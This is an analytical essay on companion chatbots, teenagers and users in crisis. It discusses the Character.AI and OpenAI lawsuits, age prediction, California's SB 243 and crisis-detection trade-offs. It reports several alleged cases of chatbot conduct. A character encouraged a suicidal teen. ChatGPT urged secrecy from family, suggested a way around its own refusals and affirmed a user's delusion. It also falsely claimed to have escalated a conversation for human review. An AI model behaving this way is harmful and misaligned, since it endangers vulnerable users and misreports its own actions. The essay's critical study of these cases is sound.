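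Continued access is the only one of the four that addresses the loss of the companion itself. Luka eventually chose it, restoring the old version for existing users but not offering it to new ones. This seems a good compromise for a feature that suits some adults and poses few dangers to them, because it preserves existing attachments without creating new ones. It works badly for a dangerous model, since the people who stay are likely to be the most attached. It also costs money for as long as anyone stays, and it would be unreasonable to expect a company to run every old model forever because some users are attached to it.

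A company going bankrupt cannot offer continued access and may not be able to give much notice. When the makers of Moxie, a companion robot for children, abruptly shut it down, families had to deal with the technical problems and their upset children. A failing company can still offer export if it built the feature at the start, while it had money and before anyone was attached.

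## Teenagers on Character.AI

A company can ask an adult what she wants before ending her attachment to a companion, and give weight to her answer. When the user is fourteen, it is less clear whose answer should count. Mill excluded children from his principle of liberty, and almost everybody accepts that adults may sometimes overrule them for their own good. But teenagers become capable of making some decisions years before others. In the *Gillick* case of 1985, the House of Lords held that a girl under sixteen could consent to contraceptive treatment without her parents' agreement if she understood enough about it. By the same reasoning, a fifteen-year-old might be able to decide to ask a chatbot about contraception, but not be able to judge how months of romantic roleplay with one could affect her.

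Much of the American argument about this has concerned Character.AI, an app where people chat with fictional characters and can create their own. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021.

### What Megan Garcia alleged

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had rehired the founders in August in a deal worth $2.7 billion. In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, Garcia (2024) alleged that the app's design was defective, that the company had aimed it at children without warning them or their parents of the dangers, and that a much safer design would have cost little or nothing extra.

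The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises the facts Garcia alleged in an amended complaint. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the summary is Garcia's version of events and not the court's findings.

In that version, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages twelve and up. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and also to a character described as a licensed therapist. He told one of the *Game of Thrones* characters, Daenerys, that his world was cruel but that he would keep living for her sake. The character asked him to stay faithful to her. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without her. He spent more time alone in his room and left the school basketball team, and his marks fell. His parents took him to a therapist,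 who knew nothing about the app and blamed social media. Shortly before he died, he messaged Daenerys, who answered him as a lover would. Garcia alleges that the character encouraged him.

In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to someone who could help. She also said the company had kept her from reading his last words by claiming them as trade secrets.

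She also rejected any contract Sewell might have made by accepting the app's terms. American law generally lets minors withdraw from contracts. An adult who clicks "accept" has at least consented in Faden and Beauchamp's institutional sense, but a child who does so may not have.

### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because the characters' words are speech and users have a right to receive it. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men the law stopped from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the characters' words were speech.

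The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the comparison did not help them unless they explained how the characters were like games, because games are protected for communicating ideas. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts are hateful.

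The free-speech group FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) concerns whether the First Amendment protects what AI systems produce. One possible argument for protection is that a model's output carries its developers' expressive choices. This is plausible, since people at a company choose what a model learns from and how it should behave. But a company that makes this argument will find it harder to say that nobody there is answerable for what a character told a child.

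The defendants also argued that product liability law did not apply because the app was a service. Courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products, and Conway cited one that refused to do so for the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. She therefore allowed Garcia to sue over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because some of its design features, such as a character saying "um" and claiming to be a real person, consist of words.

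On negligence, Conway found that the defendants had a duty because they had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. This is close to Goodin's view that responsibility falls on whoever can do most to protect the person. Conway rejected the argument that the company had the kind of duty a hospital owes to a patient in its custody. She also dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because Florida law typically requires physical contact.

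In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they also settled four other cases. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the terms are secret and the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the lawsuit. The settlement leaves undecided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death, and the ruling on speech remains one judge's provisional view.

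It also leaves open how strict the law should be. Garcia wanted strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its defective product does even if the company took reasonable care. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who objects that courts see the immediate harm but not the wider benefits of AI, so strict liability could keep useful systems off the market. His objection is stronger for general assistants than for a romantic character on an app rated for twelve-year-olds, because the benefits a court might overlook there are small, and the company could have kept most of them by admitting only adults.

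### Novels, video games and chatbots

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers based mainly at Oxford, give a detailed answer to Conway's question of how a chatbot resembles other fiction. Their paper, *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, is named after Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), a novel that people blamed for a series of suicides among young men. The paper builds on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that people engage with fiction as children play make-believe. In a game, a cup can become a stethoscope because everyone playing agrees to imagine it as one. A chatbot's text can work the same way, so a user may love a character, and act on that love, while knowing that no such person exists.

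This matters for Garcia's case because she alleged that Sewell was too immature to understand that Daenerys was not real. If he did understand, a notice that characters are made up would have done little to protect him.

The paper compares the three kinds of fiction on four points.

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control after release | Almost none | Some, through updates | Some, and it can be immediate |
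| The fictional world | Fixed | Partly fixed | Changes with each reply |
| The audience's part | Reads and interprets | Acts within set rules | Helps to create the story |
| Shape of the experience | Has chapters and an end | Usually has levels or missions | Always available, with no natural end |

Voinea and colleagues conclude that companies are more responsible for a chatbot's story than Goethe was for *Werther*, even though the user writes half of it. On their account, someone is morally responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. A company needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not which user will suffer it. Goethe couldn't know who was reading, and couldn't change a copy he had sold. A chatbot company can monitor conversations as they happen, notice that characters keep responding badly to despair, and change the software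 for everyone.

They add that companies make the fiction "leaky". The chat looks like a conversation with a friend on a messaging app, and a companion that says "I missed you" appeals to the user's ordinary sense of what people owe each other. Children and teenagers are among those most likely to lose track of where the fiction ends.

Voinea and colleagues concentrate on companies, but their two conditions can be applied to everyone else involved. Somebody who writes a character's description controls its starting point, but according to Garcia's complaint, the company's programming and training data determine most of what the character says. Google supplied computing power and, allegedly, the underlying technology. Conway let the claims against Google proceed partly because Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had warned of the dangers. Parents have some control because they can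 take away a phone, but Sewell's parents did not know what the app was, so on the facts alleged they could not have foreseen what it might do. A fourteen-year-old controls what he types but is badly placed to foresee how months of it will affect him, which is much of what it means to say that his capacity is still developing.

One drawback of this account is that it ties responsibility to monitoring. The more of its users' conversations a company reads, the more it can foresee and the more it owes, so a company that encrypts chats and can't read them may appear to owe less. Voinea and colleagues partly avoid this problem by holding that companies can anticipate some risks from the design alone.

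### Character.AI's age limit

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit over the next few weeks and closed the feature to them by 25 November. The company estimates users' ages with its own software and uses an outside firm, Persona, for further checks. In place of chat it offers teenagers "Stories", in which they pick characters and a genre, then make choices during the story.

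This turns the chatbot back into something like a video game, in the terms of the Oxford comparison. The user acts within limits, the story has stopping points, and no character seems to be waiting for her to return. It is a sensible way to keep the storytelling while removing what resembles a relationship.

Lawyers for the families told Nolan they worried about how suddenly losing access would affect dependent teenagers. Four weeks was longer than the fifteen days OpenAI later gave users of GPT-4o, and the falling limit was a form of tapering, though nobody had asked the teenagers to agree to it. Sexual and romantic role-play with children needed to stop on the first day, but the company could have let a boy who talked to a cartoon detective every evening continue for longer, and perhaps helped him find other company.

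### How many teenagers confide in chatbots

Character.AI's decision affects one app, but teenagers seek emotional support from chatbots far more widely. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) cites surveys in which 72 per cent of American teenagers had tried AI companions, and between 13 and 20 per cent had sought emotional support from AI over two months in 2025. The first figure includes people who tried a companion once out of curiosity, so the second is a better guide to how many rely on chatbots for support. Most teenagers use general assistants such as ChatGPT, which nobody designed or tested for that purpose.

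In another study they cite, 63 per cent of the teenagers and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody they did so. Some may still have discussed the problem itself with a friend or a doctor, but adults often can't supervise this use because they don't know about it. *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support* (Figueroa, 2026) reports a similar gap: 64 per cent of teenagers say they use chatbots, while 51 per cent of parents think their own teenager does.

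Teenagers tell Figueroa, a doctor who interviews them for her research, that chatbots are more available and more private than people, and often give better advice. Some ask a chatbot to explain a friend's or parent's point of view, which can stop a quarrel from getting worse. A fifteen-year-old boy told her that without a chatbot he would probably have asked his mother, whom he used to ask about everything. Her interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that some teenagers use chatbots in place of people who would have listened.

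### Bans, parental control and safer design

Some teenagers have no one at home they can safely confide in. Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl thinks she is gay, and her father has said that no gay child will live under his roof. She asks a chatbot whether something is wrong with her. She needs acceptance and accurate information, and for now she has good reason to hide both needs from her parents.

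The case for a ban is that teenagers are still learning to judge relationships, companies profit from their attachment, and safeguards keep failing. A ban is also simple to state, and nobody has to prove that a particular conversation harmed a particular child. The effect on the girl depends on the ban's scope. She loses little that she needs if it covers only companions that play friends and lovers, because she can still ask an ordinary assistant her question. But if it covers every chatbot that offers emotional support, she loses the one listener that won't tell her father. She might then lie about her age, and the software would treat her as an adult, or she might find an app run by people who care less about the law.

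One advantage of parental control is that most parents know their children and want to protect them. Garcia alleges that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and she wants Congress to guarantee parents access to their children's data. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his death. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours or turn off features such as voice and memory. Parents cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and human reviewers find signs of acute distress. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

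Even this limited system is risky for the girl, because an alert would prompt her father to ask what was wrong. Sending him full transcripts would be much worse. Garcia's request to read her son's last messages is different, because she cannot punish him for them after his death. The company's claim of trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse her. A company could let teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school nurse, to receive alerts. If the girl's life were in danger, someone would have to be told even if she objected, but it would not have to be the person she is afraid of.

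Figueroa prefers safer design to keeping teenagers off chatbots. She wants the law to require chatbots to discourage dependence, express less certainty about social matters, and encourage users to turn to parents, friends, teachers or professionals. She writes that reminding teenagers that a chatbot isn't human is not enough, because most of them know. Voinea and colleagues recommend some of the same measures, along with less memory and personalisation, time limits for minors, and tests in which staff try to provoke harmful replies before users do.

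This approach suits the girl best, provided the chatbot does not recite its advice. Asking whether there is an adult she trusts would be a good reply, unlike "Have you talked to your parents?" The approach also protects users of any age, including a fifteen-year-old who has claimed to be thirty. Its weakness is that it relies on companies to make their products less absorbing, even though absorbing products earn them more and outsiders can't easily check whether they have made the change. Voinea and colleagues accept that a company may have to restrict or withdraw a chatbot if grave harms continue despite serious efforts.

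A narrow ban and safer design work well together. A company can refuse to provide minors with a lover while still answering their questions. The girl's capacity to decide supports this division, because she can choose to ask about her sexuality in private but is much less able to consent to an artificial romance whose maker profits from each extra hour she spends on it. Preventing that romance is therefore soft paternalism.

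### Predicting a user's age

To apply a rule only to minors, a company has to know which users are minors. Asking for a date of birth stops hardly anyone. Identity documents are more reliable, but many teenagers have none, and people reasonably dislike handing them over. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had accessed a contractor's records and may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, including some submitted as proof of age.

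Age prediction is meant to estimate users' ages without asking most of them for documents. OpenAI began using it in ChatGPT in January 2026. The software bases its estimate on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how the person uses it over time. If the software estimates that the user is under 18, or can't tell, ChatGPT applies stricter rules, including a ban on romantic and sexual role-play. An adult mistaken for a minor can correct the error by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona.

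Even a fairly accurate system will misclassify many adults, because most users are adults. Suppose that 10 per cent of a million users are minors, and that the software recognises 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults. (These figures are invented.) It would flag

100,000 × 0.90 = 90,000 minors

900,000 × 0.05 = 45,000 adults

so one in three of the people it flagged would be an adult, and it would miss 10,000 minors. A company can tune the software to miss fewer minors, but it will then flag more adults. Treating an uncertain case as a child's, as OpenAI does, is right if the stricter rules are mild. An adult who can't flirt with a chatbot for a day has lost little. The error is more serious if it locks someone out of a companion she depends on, or triggers a call to a parent.

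Estimating age reduces every user's privacy, since the software has to analyze everyone's habits to find the young users. A company that estimates age to protect teenagers should not be allowed to use the same estimate to sell them things.

### SB 243 and the GUARD Act

California's SB 243 came into force on 1 January 2026 and relies mainly on safer design. Companies that run companion chatbots must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for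 at least $1,000 per violation.

SB 243's duties towards minors apply only to users the company knows to be minors, which gives companies a reason to avoid finding out users' ages. California's AB 1043 should reduce this problem from January 2027 by making operating systems and app stores pass on a user's age bracket to developers, who will then be treated as knowing it. SB 243 also barely covers romance in text. It would have required a crisis procedure in a case like the one Garcia alleged, but it would not clearly have forbidden the months of romantic conversation that came before.

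Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept from children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other harms. He feared AB 1064 would amount to a ban on chatbots for minors.

The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, goes further and would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. Figueroa reported in June 2026 that the Senate Judiciary Committee had recently voted unanimously to advance it. A bill at that stage still needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature.

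As introduced, the bill defined a companion as a chatbot designed to encourage or simulate emotional interaction, friendship or therapeutic conversation. A cautious company might decide that this definition covers a general assistant with a warm manner, and the girl could then no longer talk to it, though a narrow ban would have let her. The bill did not accept a date of birth as proof of age, and it required companies to freeze existing accounts until their owners proved their age. The widow would also have had to prove her age before resuming her evening conversations.

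## ChatGPT and users in crisis

Knowing a user's age helps a company decide what its chatbot should refuse to do with children, but the company must still decide what the chatbot should do when someone of any age writes that they want to die and doesn't want anyone told. Much of the argument about this concerns ChatGPT, partly because so many people use it and partly because of a lawsuit over the death of a sixteen-year-old boy in California.

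### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for homework, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2025), which gives the family's side and quotes only parts of his conversations with ChatGPT.

According to his family, Adam began confiding in ChatGPT that autumn, and by March he was telling it about suicide attempts that nobody else knew about. ChatGPT often suggested that he seek help, then kept talking, and at times it gave him information about methods. He got around some refusals with an excuse that they say ChatGPT had suggested.

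In late March, Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, and ChatGPT told him it was wise, for now, not to open up to her. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. Respect for a user's wishes can't excuse that reply, because at that moment he wanted someone to step in. At other times he wanted secrecy. People in crisis often want both, so a system that follows their wishes still has to choose which ones.

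The Raines also allege that OpenAI could see what was happening. Its moderation software scores messages for signs of self-harm. By their count, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty in April. ChatGPT's memory included his age. The software never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce copyrighted books. The software was far from reliable, since it gave his last photograph a self-harm score of zero.

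In their complaint, the Raines attribute ChatGPT's replies to changes in OpenAI's rules. Until May 2024, the company's guidelines required the model to refuse requests for self-harm content. New guidelines required it to let people feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation", while also not encouraging or enabling self-harm. The Raines think OpenAI wanted to keep people talking. A kinder explanation is that someone who admits to wanting to die and gets a flat refusal may conclude that nobody will listen. A model can stay in the conversation and still refuse to discuss methods.

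GPT-4o, the model Adam used, could not do this reliably. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken over long conversations. The complaint also cites OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked once, and 73.5 per cent when they continued the conversation.

The Raines want a court to make ChatGPT end any conversation in which self-harm or suicide methods come up, and to make OpenAI tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. Ending the conversation would cut off dangerous information, but it could also leave a child alone with suicidal thoughts. It seems better to refuse the information immediately and keep talking long enough to involve another person.

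### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in court on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company also blamed Adam's failure to heed warnings and other people's failure to respond to "obvious signs of distress". The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI gave the court his full transcripts under seal because it considers the family's quotations selective.

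The point about Adam's history has some force. The complaint itself quotes him as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven, so ChatGPT may not have started his suicidal thoughts. But that doesn't answer the charge that ChatGPT dealt badly with someone it could recognise as suicidal. The hundred referrals help OpenAI less than they seem to, because they imply that ChatGPT detected danger a hundred times and kept giving a response that wasn't working. If the signs were obvious to people around him, they should have been more obvious in the messages, where he described his attempts.

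OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. This argument is the weakest part of the defence, because such a rule is supposed to protect suicidal people.

No court has decided who is right. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' case with others alleging that ChatGPT harmed users' mental health. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that the judge paused them until a trial judge could take over. The plaintiffs' lawyers have said they will file more, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work*. On 14 October 2026,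 eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks

The judge's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also lists a suit by Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman told his story in the New York Times in August 2025. Brooks had no history of mental illness. In May he asked ChatGPT about the number pi, and over the next three weeks, in about 300 hours of conversation, it persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that endangered the internet. He asked for a reality check more than fifty times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He began to doubt the theory when he described it to Google's chatbot,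 Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be true.

Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) writes that when Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself, it claimed to have passed the conversation to OpenAI and marked it for human review. OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could do neither. Brooks then wrote to the company's support staff about severe psychological harm, and they replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. A false claim that help is coming is dangerous in any crisis because the person may stop looking for help.

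Adler also ran the chats through software that OpenAI had built with MIT researchers to measure emotional patterns in conversations. OpenAI had made the software public two months before Brooks's ordeal. In a sample of about 200 of ChatGPT's messages, it labelled more than 85 per cent as unwavering agreement and more than 90 per cent as affirming that Brooks was special. These labels describe how the chatbot spoke and don't diagnose delusion, so a chatbot encouraging a novelist might get them too. Adler's test shows that OpenAI had an easy way to find conversations to review, though not that it was running the software on Brooks's chats at the time.

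Brooks wanted to know whether his discovery was real. A truthful answer would have helped him and given him what he asked for, so ChatGPT would hardly have had to override his wishes.

### What a company owes when it could know

Courts have dealt with a version of this problem in psychotherapy. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Two years later, in *Bellah v. Greenspoon*, parents whose daughter had died by suicide argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them. A California appeal court refused to extend *Tarasoff* that far, partly because patients need to trust in confidentiality. But it accepted that a psychiatrist treating a suicidal patient must take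 the precautions that good practice requires.

That distinction is useful for chatbots, even though ChatGPT is not a therapist and the cases don't bind OpenAI directly. A company that can tell a user is in danger has a duty first to change how its own product behaves. The product should stop supplying information about methods, agreeing with delusions or advising her to hide things from her family. These changes disclose nothing about her and take away no choice she is entitled to, so a fairly weak suspicion justifies them. The separate duty to tell someone else requires much better evidence.

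Voinea and colleagues' account of foreseeable harm raised the worry that a company that reads more of its users' messages will have a greater duty to them, and so may prefer not to read them. That worry is smaller here because OpenAI was already scoring messages to enforce its own rules, and ignoring the scores wouldn't have made anyone's conversation more private. The duty can also depend on what a careful company would have checked, knowing that people confide in its product. A company then wouldn't reduce its duty by choosing not to look.

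### How many users are in crisis

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published on 27 October 2025, estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious trouble. The totals in the third column are based on Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users from that month.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
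| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 0.03% |

OpenAI made the estimates by working with clinicians on written guides to what such conversations look like, then measuring how often they occurred in ChatGPT's traffic. The company warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the results a lot, and that its figures might change materially. No newer figures seem to have replaced them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) still relied on them in August 2026, and noted that they came from OpenAI's own software and that nobody had independently verified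 them.

The estimates show that OpenAI can't treat conversations about suicide as isolated events. They don't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because any product with 800 million users will have many who are in despair. The estimates also leave out users who never mention their despair.

### What ChatGPT does when it detects danger

OpenAI has described a series of responses, from mild to drastic. Few conversations should go through all of them.

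1. ChatGPT replies supportively, acknowledges what the person feels and refuses to discuss methods.
2. It gives the number of a crisis line and encourages the person to contact it or someone they trust.
3. The software can pass the conversation to a different model, one that reasons for longer before it answers and follows safety rules more reliably.
4. In the most worrying cases, trained staff review what the software has found.
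5. OpenAI may then alert somebody else. For a teenager with linked parental controls, that is a parent. An adult can choose a trusted contact in advance.
6. The last resort is the emergency services. OpenAI has said it may involve them if a child is in imminent danger and it can't reach a parent. In August 2025 it said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

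The first three steps depend on how well the model responds. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. The clinicians who graded replies for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even experts don't fully agree on what makes a good answer. Diel and colleagues cite early independent analyses that still found risks after the update.

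Suicide risk is hardest for chatbots to detect at intermediate levels. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviews eleven studies. In the largest, McBain and others asked three chatbots each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. The chatbots refused the questions that experts rated most dangerous but did not distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. In another study, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every patient described to it, however urgent the case. In a third, none of 29 commercial mental health chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. These models are now old, and newer ones probably do better. Doctors also find the task hard, and Elbarbary and colleagues cite evidence that known risk factors predict suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance.

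### False alarms

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 1,000,000 people use a chatbot in a week and 1,500 of them are at risk, which matches OpenAI's 0.15 per cent. The detector catches 90 per cent of those at risk and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. (Both rates are invented.) It raises

1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 true alarms

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 false alarms

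so about 12 per cent of the people it flags are at risk. It also misses 150 people who are.

Whether to act on a flag depends on what the action does to each group. Let p be the chance that a flagged person is at risk, B the good a response does her if she is, and H the harm it does her if she isn't. The response is worth making when

pB > (1 − p)H

or, put another way, when B/H is greater than (1 − p)/p. Here that ratio is 9,985 / 1,350, or about 7.4. The good done to one person at risk has to outweigh the harm done to more than seven people who are not.

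A gentle question passes this test easily. Suppose the widow writes that she would like to be with her husband again, and the software flags it. ChatGPT could ask whether she is thinking of ending her life or means that she misses him. If she only misses him, the question may briefly startle her. A 2014 review of 13 studies by Tommy Dazzi and colleagues found none in which asking about suicide significantly increased suicidal thoughts, although people commonly fear that asking plants the idea. The question also serves as a second check, because her answer gives the system more information than her first message did.

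A police visit is different because, for every 1,350 people at risk, officers would also visit 9,985 people who had written a sad poem or a dark joke, or who missed their husbands. The visit might not help the 1,350 much either, since a police officer can frighten someone who is already desperate. Being at risk also doesn't mean someone is about to die. Elbarbary and colleagues' figures for the United States imply that more than 300 people seriously consider suicide in a year for each person who dies by it.

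Human review would make the alarms more accurate. If reviewers confirm 80 per cent of the true alarms and let through 5 per cent of the false ones (invented rates again), 1,080 people at risk and 499 others remain, so about 68 per cent are at risk. That might justify a call to a friend who has agreed to be called. But the reviewers would wrongly dismiss 270 people who are at risk. With 800 million users, the detector would also flag about nine million people a week, and checking them at two minutes each would take some 7,500 full-time staff.

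The errors also add up over time. If false alarms were independent from week to week, a user who was never at risk would have about a 41 per cent chance of at least one in a year. In practice, most false alarms would probably involve the same people, such as bereaved users, crime writers and anyone with a bleak sense of humour.

### The case for stepping in

Many suicidal crises meet the soft paternalist's condition for interfering, because the choice is not fully voluntary. Crises can be short, pain and exhaustion narrow what a person can consider, and many people in crisis are ambivalent about dying, as Adam seems to have been. A systematic review by David Owens and colleagues (2002) found that around 7 per cent of people treated in hospital after harming themselves had died by suicide more than nine years later. Not all of those treated had meant to die, but the figure suggests that getting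 someone through a crisis usually does more than postpone her death.

This supports delay, company and help with thinking more than it supports force. It also has limits, because suicidal thoughts don't prove that someone lacks decision-making capacity, any more than grief does. A dying patient who has considered for months how she wants her life to end may be making a voluntary choice, and permanently stopping her would require hard paternalism. A chatbot probably can't distinguish her from someone in a passing crisis. It can reasonably refuse to help either of them die, but it has no similar justification for reporting her to the authorities for discussing the subject.

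The soft paternalist's argument applies more clearly to Brooks. He acted on a false belief that ChatGPT had encouraged, and correcting that belief would have left him free to continue.

### Surveillance, coercion and silence

To find 1,500 people, the software has to examine the messages of a million. Companies already scan messages to catch people who break their rules, so most of the added intrusion comes later, when staff read a conversation or the company records that somebody was suicidal. Such a record, like an estimate of a user's age, should be used only for safety.

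Other critics fear what happens after the alert. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz argued for decades that adults have a right to end their lives and that coercive prevention treats them as children. People who reject that view may still doubt that coercion works. Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) studied involuntary hospitalisation in a Pennsylvania county by comparing similar people who happened to be assessed by stricter or more lenient doctors. For patients whom some doctors would have hospitalised and others would not, being held in hospital nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. The result doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would admit, but a chatbot's alerts would produce many borderline cases.

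Fear of coercion leads some people to hide suicidal thoughts. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 psychotherapy patients why they had hidden such thoughts from their therapist. Seventy per cent feared practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalization, and nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced. The same fear could make a detector miss more people. If a quarter of the 1,500 people at risk stopped mentioning suicidal thoughts, the detector would catch about 1,010 people instead of 1,350, and the 375 who stopped would also lose the supportive reply.

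*A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 people in the UK who live with mental health conditions and had used language models for support. They valued having a listener that was immediately available and didn't judge them, and being able to disclose things at their own pace. Most had been in therapy or had some other standard of comparison. They used chatbots for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but considered them inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. They also took steps to protect their privacy.

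Purohit and Heuer see this as competence, and they criticise designers who assume that such users need protecting from themselves. The interviews support them up to a point. A system that rang a relative at the first dark remark would take away the control over disclosure that these people came for. But this was a small group who agreed to talk about their habits, probably while fairly well, and their answers don't show how they would judge a chatbot's limits during a crisis. Purohit and Heuer also ask whether protecting users should be left to the users, which clearly can't work when a crisis is at its worst.

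### Instructions given while well

Asking someone beforehand is one way to step in without simply overruling her. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Psychiatrists call a similar arrangement a Ulysses contract, after his Latin name, or a self-binding directive. A person who is well states what others should do if she becomes ill in a particular way, even if she objects at the time.

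Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder. 82 per cent endorsed self-binding directives, and about 12 per cent rejected them. Most of those who endorsed them said that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell, and they regarded the wishes they had while well as more truly theirs. In Ben-Moshe's terms, acting on such a directive is internal paternalism, but it involves less guesswork because the person has already stated her own standards.

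A chatbot could offer this in its settings. While feeling well, the widow might write that if she ever talks of ending her life, the chatbot should first ask her about it directly, then offer to ring her friend from the choir, and message the friend itself only if she stops answering. She could also rule out the police and forbid the company to share her words. Her friend may still get a needless message after a false alarm, but the widow accepted that risk in advance, so it wrongs her much less than if a company had sent the message on its own initiative.

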